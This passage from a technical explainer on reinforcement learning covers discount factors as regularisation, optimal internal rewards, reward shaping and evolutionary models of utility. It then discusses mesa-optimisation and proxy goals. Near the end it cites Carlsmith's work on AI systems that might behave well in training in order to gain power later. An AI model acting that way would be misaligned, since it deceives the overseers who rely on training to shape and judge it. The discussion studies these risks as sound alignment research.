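The penalty discourages large estimates, including accidentally large ones. But it acts on a state only when that state appears in the data, so states the agent has seldom visited, where accidentally large estimates are most likely, get the least regularisation, and states it has never visited get none. Amit and colleagues predicted that a lower discount factor would help less when the data covered the states unevenly, and they confirmed this in random environments on a four-by-four grid. The lower discount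 factor also helped more when data were scarce, and when the agent moved slowly around the grid, so that a short run was less representative of the whole grid.

They then trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps and judged them by their total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 did best, and with fewer steps, lower values were generally better. The results varied widely between tasks. A standard penalty on the size of the network's weights sometimes worked better than a lower discount factor and sometimes worse, so designers don't always have to shorten the horizon to prevent overfitting.

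### Why a shorter horizon is equivalent to a blurred model

Rathnam and colleagues found a different equivalence for agents that plan with a model. An agent with a lower discount factor chooses the same policy as one that keeps the designer's γ but plans with a blurred version of the model. To blur the model, take some fixed distribution v over next states, the same for every state and action, and mix it into the transition probabilities:

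(1 − ε)T(s′ | s, a) + εv(s′)

The mixing weight ε is (γ − γₚ)/γ, so γₚ = (1 − ε)γ. It is as if, at each step, there were a probability ε that the agent's action had no effect and its next state was picked at random.

The proof assumes a finite number of states and runs that never end, and it has four steps.

1. Put the blurred model into the Bellman equation with the designer's γ. The future part splits in two:

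   Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + γε Σ v(s′) max Q(s′, a′)

2. The last sum runs over all possible next states, and neither v(s′) nor max Q(s′, a′) depends on the current state or action. The whole final term is therefore the same number everywhere, which we can call c.

3. Adding c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. The agent receives the extra c at every step whatever it does, so with an effective discount factor of γ(1 − ε), every value rises by the same c/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). We can therefore drop c.

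4. What remains is the Bellman equation with the original transition probabilities T and a discount factor of γ(1 − ε), which is γₚ.

With γₚ = 0.5, the coin robot with a single corridor and vault valued the coin at the door at 1 and the walk to the vault at 0.75. A second robot uses the designer's γ of 0.9 and a blurred model with ε = 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. In this model, v always puts the robot back at the door, even after it has finished a run. Solving the Bellman equation gives c = 2, which adds 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 to every value, so the coin is now worth 5 and the walk 4.75. The second robot expects much more reward than the first because it expects many more chances at the coin, but it still prefers the coin by the same margin of 0.25.

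Any other v would also leave the choice unchanged. If v always ended the run for good, c would be zero, and discounting would have its older interpretation as a chance that the run stops. The theorem generalises that interpretation, because the interruption can send the agent anywhere, provided the destination doesn't depend on what the agent was doing.

### Regularisation in the wrong places

The blurred model has a natural interpretation in statistics. A common way to keep an estimate from following a small sample too closely is to add imaginary observations to the real ones. These represent a prior, meaning what the learner assumes before it sees any data. If an agent has seen what follows a certain action in a certain state n times, and the prior is worth m imaginary observations, then the prior gets a weight of m/(m + n) in the final estimate. Setting this weight equal to ε shows how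 large a prior the lower discount factor implies:

m = n(γ − γₚ)/γₚ

For γ = 0.99 and γₚ = 0.9, ε is about 0.091 and m is one tenth of n. If the agent has seen a state and action together 20 times, the implied prior has the same weight as 2 observations. After 200 times, it has the same weight as 20.

A prior is useful because it steadies estimates based on little data, and its influence should fade as observations accumulate. But the lower discount factor gives the prior the same 9.1% weight however much data there is, so the prior's strength grows in proportion to the data. The agent pulls an estimate from 200 observations toward the prior as heavily as one from 20, even though the variance from random error is ten times higher with 20.

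Rathnam and colleagues propose setting the weight separately for each state and action, to minimise the expected squared error in the estimated transition probabilities. They use a uniform prior, which makes all N states equally likely to come next. The expected error has two parts:

(1 − ε)² × Σ T(1 − T)/n + ε² × Σ (1/N − T)²

The first part comes from having a limited sample, and the second from the prior being wrong. The total is smallest when

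ε* = K/(K + n), with K = Σ T(1 − T) / Σ (1/N − T)²

In effect, K is the number of imaginary observations, and it doesn't grow with n. If an action always leads to the same next state, K is zero and the agent should trust its data completely. As the true probabilities approach a uniform distribution, K grows without limit.

Suppose that there are ten states and that an action leads to any of five of them with probability 0.2 each. Then K = 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the two methods compare as follows:

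| | Seen 20 times | Seen 200 times |
|---|---|---|
| Prior implied by γₚ = 0.9 | 2 observations | 20 observations |
| Weight of that prior | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Prior that minimises error | 8 observations | 8 observations |
| Weight of that prior | 28.6% | 3.8% |

The agent doesn't know the true probabilities in the formula for K, so it has to estimate them from the same scarce data. Rathnam and colleagues handled this by drawing many plausible sets of probabilities and choosing the weight with the lowest average error across them.

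They first checked the theorem by giving the agent equal amounts of data on every state and action, and the lower discount factor and the uniform prior produced identical losses. They then let the amounts vary by chance in three small environments. Even this mild unevenness was enough for a uniform prior of fixed size to beat the lower discount factor over a range of settings. Their own method, which needed no tuning, beat the lower discount factor and did about as well as the fixed prior or better.

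A lower discount factor also does badly when actions have very different effects, because it implies the same prior for all of them. In River Swim, one of the three environments, one action takes the agent left with the current, and with the other the agent tries to swim right against it, towards a larger reward. Rathnam and colleagues gave the agent a prior based on which way each action usually moves it, and its loss fell below that of both other methods. This prior used knowledge about the environment that a designer won't always have.

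They also used a more realistic simulator of a type of brain tumour, with parameters fitted to patient data. Each month, the agent decides whether to give a chemotherapy drug. Its reward is the reduction in tumour size, minus a penalty if it gives the drug. The lower discount factor and the fixed uniform prior performed about equally well, so this result gives little support to the argument about uneven data. But a badly chosen setting for either could raise the loss considerably, while the separate weights came close to the lowest loss without tuning. Avoiding tuning would matter in medicine, where a designer may have too few records to set some aside for choosing a discount factor.

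*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) extends the work to agents that learn values without a model. For these agents, lowering the discount factor gives the same policy as averaging the value of every next state with one fixed number, which makes states look more alike than they do in the data. The remedy of setting the weights separately, here to minimise errors in the values, didn't carry over well. It often pushed the weights to 0 or 1, and it did worse than a single weight for everything. A good policy depends on how values compare with one another, and reducing the error in each value on its own can distort that comparison.

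The results for agents with a model were also more mixed in the longer paper. In a grid world that replaced one of the original environments, the fixed prior and the lower discount factor performed about the same. In a version of River Swim with continuous positions, separate weights did better than any single weight, including no regularisation. Rathnam and colleagues acknowledge that accurate transition probabilities don't guarantee a good policy. In River Swim, for example, an agent that overestimates its chance of swimming right will still choose the correct policy, while one that underestimates it by a smaller amount may swim left.

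### Impatience or a belief about control

The equivalence complicates the claim that a lower discount factor changes an agent's objective. An agent that plans with γₚ = 0.9 in its estimated model behaves exactly like one that has the designer's γ of 0.99 but expects its actions to have no effect on about one step in eleven. We can say that the agent cares less about the future than the designer does, or that it cares just as much but believes it has less control over it. We can also use the slowed world of Jiang and colleagues, in which the agent is as patient as the designer but expects nothing to change on ten steps out of eleven.

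Moving the agent to a new environment would not tell us which description is right. The theorem holds for any rewards and transition probabilities, so the impatient agent and the patient one with a blurred model would still behave alike, as long as the mixing weight stayed the same. It is generally hard to separate an agent's goals from its beliefs by watching its behaviour, and this is a particularly clear case. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't tell that the designer gave it a lower discount factor.

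The two descriptions imply different behaviour if the agent learns. An agent that blurs its model because it is unsure should blur it less as data accumulate, and its behaviour should become more far-sighted. An agent with a fixed γₚ of 0.9 keeps discounting at the same rate however well it knows its environment. The separate weights that Rathnam and colleagues propose also cannot be described as impatience, even with a discount factor that varies by state and action. The proof requires the extra term c to be the same everywhere, and separate weights make it vary.

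## Why might a short-sighted agent do better with a different goal?

If an agent can only search a short way ahead, its designer can still change what it searches for. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program. Its designer wants it to win, but a win usually lies far beyond the positions the program can examine. Also rewarding the program for taking the opposing queen gives it a goal within reach of its search. It may then win more games, even though the designer does not care about queens as such.

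The coin robot with a planning depth of 2 has the same difficulty. It takes the single coin at the door because its search stops before it picks up the three coins in the vault. If the designer adds an internal reward of 1.5 for stepping into the corridor, the robot values walking on at 1.5 and leaves the single coin. From the corridor, its search reaches the three coins, and it collects them. Its score on the designer's own objective, which gives no reward for stepping into the corridor, rises from 1 to 2.43.

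### The optimal reward problem

Sorg calls the search for the best internal reward the optimal reward problem. In symbols, the best reward is

R* = argmax over R of E[U(h) | agent G plans with R in environment M]

Here h is the agent's whole history in the environment, and U(h) is the return the designer assigns to it. The agent G keeps its planning depth and all its other limits, and only its internal reward R varies. In principle, the designer can solve the problem by running the agent with each candidate reward, computing U(h), and keeping the candidate that gives the highest value.

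Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the best internal reward can never do worse than the designer's own reward, as long as that reward is one of the candidates. Whether it does better depends on the agent as well as the task.

### A bonus for actions not taken recently

Sorg and colleagues tested the idea on the simulated bird in its three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see where the worm is, and it learns from experience what its actions do. When the worm is too far away for its search to reach, the bird moves at random. It is then slow to get within range, because it has to back out of one dead end and find its way into another.

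The researchers gave the bird an internal reward with two parts:

R(s, a) = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The second part of the formula is a bonus for taking an action that the bird has not taken recently in that state. The bonus is 0 if the bird took the action one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.99 after a hundred. With β₂ = 0, the formula reduces to the designer's reward. With β₂ above 0, even a bird that looks only one step ahead has a reason to choose one action over another, and it explores the corridors systematically.

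For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the weights β₁ and β₂ that led the bird to eat the most worms in 10,000 steps. They then compared the best internal reward with the plain worm reward over 200,000 steps, averaging 200 trials at each depth.

- At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan at all. It acts at random whatever its reward, so the bonus made no difference.
- Between depths 0 and 8 the bonus brought large gains. In some cases the bird did as well as, or better than, a bird with the plain reward that searched two steps deeper.
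- From depth 8 upwards the search reaches a worm from every square. The plain reward already produced the best possible behaviour, and no other reward could improve on it.

A gain equivalent to searching two steps deeper is substantial because the bird has five actions, so two more steps can mean examining 25 times as many action sequences.

Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern with other kinds of limit, with the largest benefit at some intermediate level. They also conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from an internal reward that differs from the designer's, because it would already maximise the designer's reward. A different reward has less to correct as the range of agents that a designer can build widens. The conjecture fits the results at depths 8 and 9, but the corridors are a weak test because the researchers built them to show the effect, chose a bonus that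 they expected to help, and tuned its weight separately for each depth.

### Limits other than depth

A different reward can also help when planning depth is not the problem. Singh and colleagues used the same corridors but let the bird see the worm only when it was on the worm's square. This bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but its model could not represent where the worm might be. The model predicted food in places where the bird had eaten before, and with the plain reward the bird usually got stuck. It ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate about 61. With the best internal reward, which weighted the bonus for neglected actions nearly seven times as heavily as eating, the bird ate about 409.

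Sorg and colleagues also built a room with two dark squares in the middle that the bird could not tell apart. With the plain reward, the bird kept entering the dark area and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best internal reward included a penalty for actions whose results the model predicted badly. With that reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoided the dark squares. The same reward weights also worked in a second environment, where a fan blew the bird off course in a way its model could not represent, because the penalty was matched to a weakness the agent still had there. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step, against 0.0335 with the plain reward and 0.0806 with weights tuned for the fan.

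A short life can also limit an agent. Singh and colleagues simulated an agent that lived for 20,000 steps among two boxes. It could eat only in the second half of its life, by opening a closed box and eating immediately. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one penalized a hungry agent less just after it opened a box (−0.01 instead of −0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and had already learned to open them when food became available. Some other rewards led to even more box-opening, but those agents neglected to eat, which is a risk of rewarding a means as though it were an end.

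### Supplying the missing future

A designer can also leave the goal alone and give the planner an estimate of what lies beyond its search. Chess programs have done this since Claude Shannon proposed it in 1950. The planner adds up the rewards along each path to depth H and then adds a score L for the state where the path stops:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H L(s_H)

This is called leaf evaluation because the states at the edge of a search are the leaves of its tree. If the depth-2 coin robot scores the vault at 3, it values walking on at 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 and makes the right choice. If L is the true optimal value V*, the return the best policy would earn from that state, the cut-off does no harm at any depth. A designer who knew V* would already have solved the problem, so in practice L is an estimate.

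Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, puts the same information into the reward. The designer chooses a function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a more promising state earns a bonus, and a move to a less promising one costs something. If Φ is equal to V*, one step of lookahead is enough. The expected shaped reward for action a is then

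R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a and following the best policy afterwards. Since V*(s) is the value of the best action, the difference is zero for that action and negative for any worse one. The agent only has to choose the action with the highest immediate reward.

For the coin robot, V* is 2.43 at the door, 2.7 in the corridor, 3 in the vault and 0 once the run has ended:

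| Action | Designer's reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin at the door | 1 | 0 − 2.43 | −1.43 |
| Walk into the corridor | 0 | 0.9 × 2.7 − 2.43 | 0 |
| Walk on into the vault | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2.7 | 0 |
| Quit in the corridor | 0 | 0 − 2.7 | −2.7 |
| Take the three coins | 3 | 0 − 3 | 0 |
| Quit in the vault | 0 | 0 − 3 | −3 |

A robot that cared only about its next reward would walk to the vault and empty it.

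Shaping does this without changing which policy is best over the full horizon. If we add up the shaping terms along a path, discounting each as usual, we get

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^H Φ(s_H) − γ^(H−1) Φ(s_(H−1))]

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends. The sum telescopes to

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part approaches zero as H grows, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This holds for any Φ, even a badly wrong one. A plain bonus for entering the corridor could change the ranking, because if the robot could step back out to the door, it could collect the bonus repeatedly.

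When the search stops at depth H, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) also remains, and leaf evaluation with L = Φ adds exactly this term. Sorg, Singh and Lewis use this in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* to prove that the two methods are equivalent. Every leaf evaluation has a matching shaping term that gives each path the same score, apart from a constant.

### Correcting for a low discount factor

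Shaping on its own does not spare a learning agent the work of looking far ahead, because the agent still learns with the designer's discount factor. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* lowers the discount factor as well, to γₚ, and adds a term to make up for the weight that later rewards lose. With h as the rough guess at long-term value, the new reward is

r + (γ − γₚ)h(s′)

We can derive this from shaping. Take the shaping term with the designer's γ and split it:

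γh(s′) − h(s) = (γ − γₚ)h(s′) + [γₚh(s′) − h(s)]

For an agent that plans with γₚ, the part in brackets telescopes and has no effect on its choices. The other part is the new term, which gives the coin robot with γ = 0.9 and γₚ = 0.5 an extra 0.4 × h(s′) at each step. If h equals V*, the vault is worth 3, the corridor 0.4 × 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.7, and walking on from the door 0.4 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.43. These match the designer's values, even though the robot discounts at 0.5.

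Only differences in h between states matter, so adding the same amount to h in every state doesn't change the agent's choices. An inaccurate h can still lead to a large loss. If h is within ε of V* everywhere, apart from such a constant, the loss is at most ε(1 − γₚ)²/(1 − γ)², or 25ε for this robot. A guess that puts states in roughly the right order may still do well. In the paper's example, a chain of ten positions with γ = 0.9 and γₚ = 0.45, the agent found the best policy when h came from a policy that moved at random, whose values happened to follow the same trend as the true ones. It did not find the best policy when h came from a short-sighted policy, even though that policy earned more than the random one from the starting position.

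In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach a target, the designer's reward was −1 at every step until the arm arrived. Agents trained with this reward or a shaped reward struggled, but an agent with a lower discount factor and a guess based on distance to the target learned quickly. Guesses fitted to earlier data also sped up learning in four other robot tasks, though the gain was minor in one, and in another the agent may have settled on a worse policy. Lowering the discount factor alone, with the guess h set to zero, did not improve on the ordinary learner, so the information in h contributed to the gains.

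Tessler and Mannor's method, reward tweaking, learns a replacement reward from the agent's own experience, with the aim of making an agent with a low discount factor maximise the undiscounted total of the original rewards. Such a reward exists for any γₚ above 0, because the designer can divide the reward at step t by γₚᵗ to cancel the discounting. With γₚ = 0.5, the three coins in the vault would count as 12 when the robot takes them two steps later, which discounting reduces to 12 × 0.25 = 3. At γₚ = 0 the agent considers only its next reward, and a full ranking of paths may be impossible. For example, suppose one first step can lead to a total of 2 or −1, depending on what the agent does next, and another leads to 1. The paths totalling 2 and −1 share a first step and so get the same first reward, which means the path totalling 1 can't be ranked between them.

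In practice, Tessler and Mannor train a network to assign rewards. They compare pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour and adjust the network so that the stretch with the higher original total also gets the higher discounted total. They tested the method on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, with five training runs for each setting. The average scores, by the designer's undiscounted measure, were:

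| Discount factor in training | Original reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 | 801 |
| 0.95 | 523 | 970 |
| 0.97 | 678 | 2,266 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 | 2,996 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 | 3,405 |
| 1 | 1,474 | 1,331 |

Scores varied a lot between runs, but the pattern resembles the one for the bird. The gain was largest at intermediate horizons and small at a discount factor of 0.99, where the agent already looked far enough ahead. At the shortest horizons, a good reward was hard to learn. At a discount factor of 1, learning itself was unstable, and a different reward did not fix that.

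### Errors that a value estimate cannot repair

If a planner's only fault is that it stops too early, scoring the states where its search ends by their true optimal value corrects the fault completely. Sorg, Singh and Lewis show that no other internal reward can do better than this kind of leaf evaluation in that case. Most practical planners also have noisy estimates, because they try out a limited number of possible futures. Choosing the action with the highest estimate then favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance. These errors arise throughout the search, but a leaf evaluation acts only where the search ends.

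A general reward can be applied anywhere along a path. Suppose two paths have the same start and end states, but one goes through a place where the planner's estimates are unreliable. Leaf evaluation and shaping adjust both paths by the same amount, while a general reward can lower the value of the unreliable path without changing the other.

Sorg and colleagues compared the methods in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits, where falling into a pit sent the agent back to the start. Moves went wrong 20% of the time, and one planner sampled only two outcomes for each action. Unrestricted rewards, which the researchers tuned while the agent ran, brought this planner close to the best possible behaviour at every depth they tried. Leaf evaluations did worse, and even with the true optimal values at the leaves, a depth-1 planner beat a depth-3 planner because the deeper search accumulated more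 sampling errors on the way to the leaves.

In a version of the maze where moves never failed, the researchers tested a planner that tried out 100 possible runs before each action. Its early trial runs often ended in pits, which made good routes look bad. With unrestricted rewards, behaviour was again close to the best at all depths. At depth 5, leaf scores tuned to this planner also did better than the true optimal values, even though the optimal values were the most accurate estimate of future reward.

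Shaping preserves the designer's objective, so an agent that later gains a longer horizon will still pursue it. But shaping works poorly for an agent that cannot reach the best policy at any horizon, such as the bird that could not see the worm. Singh and colleagues note that this bird needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently.

### Why people have a taste for food

Economists have asked a similar question about evolution. Natural selection favours people who leave more descendants, yet people want food, sex and warmth for their own sake. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask in *Information, evolution and utility* why selection did not produce people who want only descendants and treat everything else as a means to that end.

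In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. Its probability is p if the agent accepts and q if the agent rejects. The agent knows neither number, but it receives a signal about each and turns the signals into estimates with a fixed rule. Let δ be the estimated probability of success from accepting minus the estimate from rejecting. Success has a utility of 1, failure has a utility of 0, and the act of accepting has a utility of y, which stands for the taste for food. The agent accepts if

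y + δ > 0

With y = 0, the agent eats only when it believes eating will help it reproduce. A positive y pushes it to eat even when it believes eating is slightly harmful.

Samuelson and Swinkels treat evolution as a designer that picks the y with the highest chance of success. Let Δ = p − q be the true difference. They assume that the average of Δ never falls as δ rises, and they show that the best y satisfies

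E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The agent should be indifferent exactly when its signals imply that the two choices are equally good on average. If the agent interprets its signals correctly, this happens at δ = 0, so the best y is zero and the agent needs no taste for food.

In one example, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about q is random noise between 0 and 1, which the agent treats as accurate. When the agent thinks the choices are equal, accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best y is 1/3, which raises the agent's chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. A perfectly informed agent would reach about 55.6%, so the taste for food only partly makes up for what the agent doesn't know.

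Once the agent processes information imperfectly, y = 0 is best only by coincidence, because under any fixed rule the gains from some signals would have to balance the losses from others exactly. This result depends crucially on the assumption that one rule must serve many situations. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by arguing that selection can easily make people like carrots a little more, but can hardly build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on health.

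The best y, the extra utility the agent's goal gives to an act, depends on the agent's errors when it is nearly indifferent, because only then does a small push change its choice. It doesn't measure the act's value, because an act whose benefits the agent already understands needs no utility of its own. Nor does it correct the agent's average error. Suppose the agent estimates the advantage of accepting an option as δ, and the true advantage is on average 0.1 + 0.5δ. An agent that usually estimates δ at 0.6 overrates the option, which is really worth 0.4. Yet the best y is +0.2, which pushes the agent further towards accepting, because accepting and refusing are equally good when δ = −0.2.

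Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that impatience could be a correction of this kind. The pleasure of eating comes at once, while its effects on survival come later. Extra discounting after the first moment therefore gives the taste for food more weight relative to the agent's beliefs about whether eating is wise. It has less effect on a decision to go hunting, because nearly everything of value comes later. If people judge hunting conditions better than they judge the risk of famine, present bias would be useful because it gives their beliefs more influence over hunting than over eating.

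*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) reaches a related conclusion from a model in which evolution has a signal about what has worked over many generations, and the individual has a signal about local conditions, such as where the food is. Evolution cannot pass on its signal as knowledge but can build it into the individual's utility. Under fairly general conditions, a utility equal to offspring plus a term for the act itself leads the individual to the best choice given both signals, while a utility for offspring alone almost never does.

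In their simplest example, the individual chooses a number x, and fitness falls with the square of its distance from an unknown target. The signals s and t are independent noisy readings of the target. The best utility is

fitness − [λ/(1 − λ)] × (x − s)²

where λ is Nature's share of the total precision of the two signals. Maximising it leads the individual to choose x = λs + (1 − λ)t, the correct weighted average. If s = 4, t = 8 and the signals are equally precise, the individual chooses 6. If Nature's signal is four times as precise, λ is 0.8, the penalty is four times as heavy, and the individual chooses 4.8.

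Rayo and Robson illustrate the role of precision with a trek across Baffin Island in northern Canada. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a bear, so a strong built-in fear of bears does little harm. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and their own judgement of the crossing is valuable.

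### From limited information to limited depth

Both economic models are about limited information, so their theorems prove nothing about planning depth. Their agents consider the final outcome of a choice but misjudge how likely it is. A depth-limited planner may have a perfect model of its environment and still never reach the final outcome in its search.

The decision rule still applies to the depth-2 coin robot. The robot values walking on at 0 and the coin at 1, so its δ is −1, although the true difference is 2.43 − 1 = 1.43. A bonus y for walking on corrects its choice if y is greater than 1. Suppose that vaults in different buildings hold different numbers of coins. The robot's δ is −1 in all of them because its search never reaches the coins, so its judgement carries no information about which vaults are worth the walk. A designer who must use a single y does best to override that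 judgement with a bonus above 1 if the vaults hold more than about 1.23 coins on average, and to give no bonus if they hold fewer. Samuelson and Swinkels find the same thing for agents with uninformative signals, and they give the urge to blink as an example of a drive that leaves almost no room for judgement.

At depth 3, the robot's δ equals the true difference in every building, and the best y is zero. This agrees with the conjecture that unlimited agents need no separate internal reward. It also means that a bonus that helped the shallow robot could mislead a deeper one.

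In all these cases, a process outside the agent selects its goal based on the results that goal produces. Sorg and colleagues ran the bird simulation repeatedly with different weights, and in the economic models natural selection acts on results over whole lifetimes. Whether gradient-based training favours such goals when nobody has specified them is a separate question, because it adjusts a network's parameters without necessarily selecting the goal separately from the rest of the agent.

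## Does penalising computation lead training to select proxy goals?

When a designer trains a neural network without writing an internal reward, any goal inside the network is a by-product of training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that penalising computation time makes the network less likely to plan at all, but makes a network that does plan more likely to pursue a proxy goal. The argument is plausible, but its premises don't always hold, and experiments have not yet isolated the effect.

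### Learned planners and learned objectives

The criterion by which a learned planner chooses among possible actions is its learned objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-objective. They summarise its relation to training in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_train(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_learned(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy the planner works out. The learned objective, O_learned, appears only in the second line, where the planner uses it to choose a policy. Training scores the policy with its own objective, O_train, and never scores O_learned directly.

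Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that nothing else turns it on. The reward depends only on the lamp. A planner whose goal is light and one whose goal is button presses will both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward. Training scores only what a planner does, so it doesn't separate the two goals, even though the training data in principle contain enough information to do so, because the reward arrives ten seconds after the press.

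When two goals earn equal reward, something other than reward must determine which one training selects. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger points to inductive biases, meaning a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that score equally well. A penalty on computation is a bias that the designer adds on purpose. A time penalty favours the planner whose goal is to press the button over the one whose goal is light, because only the latter has to work out that the button controls the lamp.

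### A proxy as work done in advance

Hubinger and colleagues describe a proxy goal as a form of pre-computation. A planner that pursues the designer's objective directly must infer, each time it runs, which things in its surroundings serve that objective. Training can make this inference once and build the result into the learned objective. The planner then has more computation left for planning and avoids mistakes in the inference.

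Like the economists, Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe without that reasoning. In the economists' models, such tastes made up for poor information, but here they save computation. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour proxies more strongly in complex environments, where there is more to infer and there are more possible proxies.

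### Why a time penalty cuts both ways

A network can perform well by planning or by relying on habits that training has tuned. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model. Training has a total amount P of "optimisation power", roughly proportional to the number of training steps, and the environment contains N situations that each need their own policy. The network can do an amount x of searching in whatever situation it meets, but building a network that can search this much uses up f(x) of the training effort. The remaining effort goes into habits and has to cover all N situations. The best x maximises

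(P − f(x))/N + x

If f(x) = x², for example, the best amount of search x is N/2, where N is the number of situations. That is 1 for two situations and 10 for twenty, so varied environments favour planners. The model contains no time penalty, but we can add one by subtracting c for each unit of search, which changes the last term from x to (1 − c)x. The best x then falls to N(1 − c)/2. With twenty situations and c = 0.5, the network does 5 units of search instead of 10, and at c = 1 it does none.

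The same penalty also affects the choice among planners. Suppose that training could produce any of three networks for some task, and that it subtracts a fixed price from the score for each step of computation:

| Network | Score before penalty | Steps | Net score at price 0.01 | Net score at price 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the designer's objective | 10 | 100 | 9 | 0 |
| Planner with a proxy | 9.5 | 20 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
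| Habits only | 8 | 2 | 7.98 | 7.8 |

With no penalty, training selects the planner with the designer's objective. It selects the planner with a proxy objective at penalty rates between about 0.006 and 0.083, and habits at higher rates. A mild penalty can therefore be worse than either none or a heavy one. The range in which training selects the proxy planner would disappear if the habits scored 9.4 instead of 8, because as the rate rose they would overtake the first planner before the proxy planner did.

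Whether a penalty makes a proxy-seeking planner more likely depends on how much it changes the chance that training produces a planner and the chance that a planner has a proxy goal. Suppose that without a penalty these chances are 50% and 40%, so the chance of getting a proxy-seeking planner is 20%. If a penalty changes the two figures to 20% and 80%, the combined chance falls to 16%. If it changes them to 30% and 80%, the combined chance rises to 24%. Hubinger and colleagues give no estimates for real systems.

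A penalty on description length, which depends on a program's size and not its running time, has different effects. A network can get through one long maze by storing every turn or by storing a short search procedure that solves any maze. The search procedure is smaller, so this penalty favours planners even when training contains a single maze. It can also favour proxies, because there are many possible proxies and some are simpler than the designer's objective. For example, early humans could see food and feel pain but could not perceive DNA, so a goal of spreading their genes would have needed a built-in description of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues count weight decay and similar penalties on parameters as pressure towards short descriptions, so the usual forms of regularisation in neural networks may encourage both planners and proxies.

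### When the premises hold

Pre-computation helps only if pursuing the proxy reliably serves the designer's objective during training. The link need not be perfect, but a designer can weaken it by training the agent often on situations where the proxy fails. If the proxy planner in the table scored 7 instead of 9.5, the habits would do better than it at every level of the computation penalty.

For a penalty on computation to favour a proxy, the designer's objective must also take a lot of computation to work out. This is doubtful in CoinRun, where the coin is visible on the screen and heading for it takes little more reasoning than heading right. The agents learned to run right anyway, without a time penalty, so learning a proxy is not by itself evidence that training favoured less computation. Langosco and colleagues leave open which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

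Even when working out how to achieve an objective takes a lot of computation, training can store the answer without changing the goal. A child who wanted only descendants could have a built-in belief that pain is bad for its chances of having them, and would not need to work this out each time it risked getting hurt. Similarly, a chess program scores the position where its search stops instead of searching to the end of the game. This seems to be the weakest point in the argument that penalising computation favours proxy goals, because a stored belief saves most of the computation that a proxy goal would.

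A stored belief may not stay tied to the original goal, though. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He suggests that such a system might store the conclusion "do well in training", and that training could then fix this conclusion in place and remove the goal that led to it. The same could happen to a harmless goal that the network no longer needs to use.

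Finally, extra reasoning must put the network at a disadvantage. Most neural networks run a fixed number of layers for each input, so a network that reasons less doesn't finish sooner. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 essay, points out that gradient descent can't adjust running time in standard training. A fixed limit can still create a disadvantage if the network needs all its layers, because layers used to infer what matters are then unavailable for planning. The inference doesn't reduce the computation available for planning if the network has layers to spare, and reduces it only slightly if the network has a memory that lets it draw a conclusion once and reuse it.

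### Habits without a goal

One reply to the argument is that a strong enough time penalty solves the problem by eliminating planners. A network that has only habits has no learned objective that could be wrong. It may still behave badly in a new environment, but it can't search for new ways to achieve an unwanted goal.

This reply works best for narrow tasks. Tic-tac-toe has simple rules for perfect play, so a network gains nothing by searching. Chess has too many positions for a network to store a response to each, and the strongest programs rely on search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks a system learns as another way to avoid planners, but a designer who wants a system for varied and unfamiliar work can't restrict them much.

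A habit can also look like a goal from the outside. An agent with a habit of running right and an agent that plans how to get to the right will take the same route through a familiar level. If something blocks that route, only the planner can work out another one, and this extra capability means its mistaken goal does more harm.

### Speed priors and scheming

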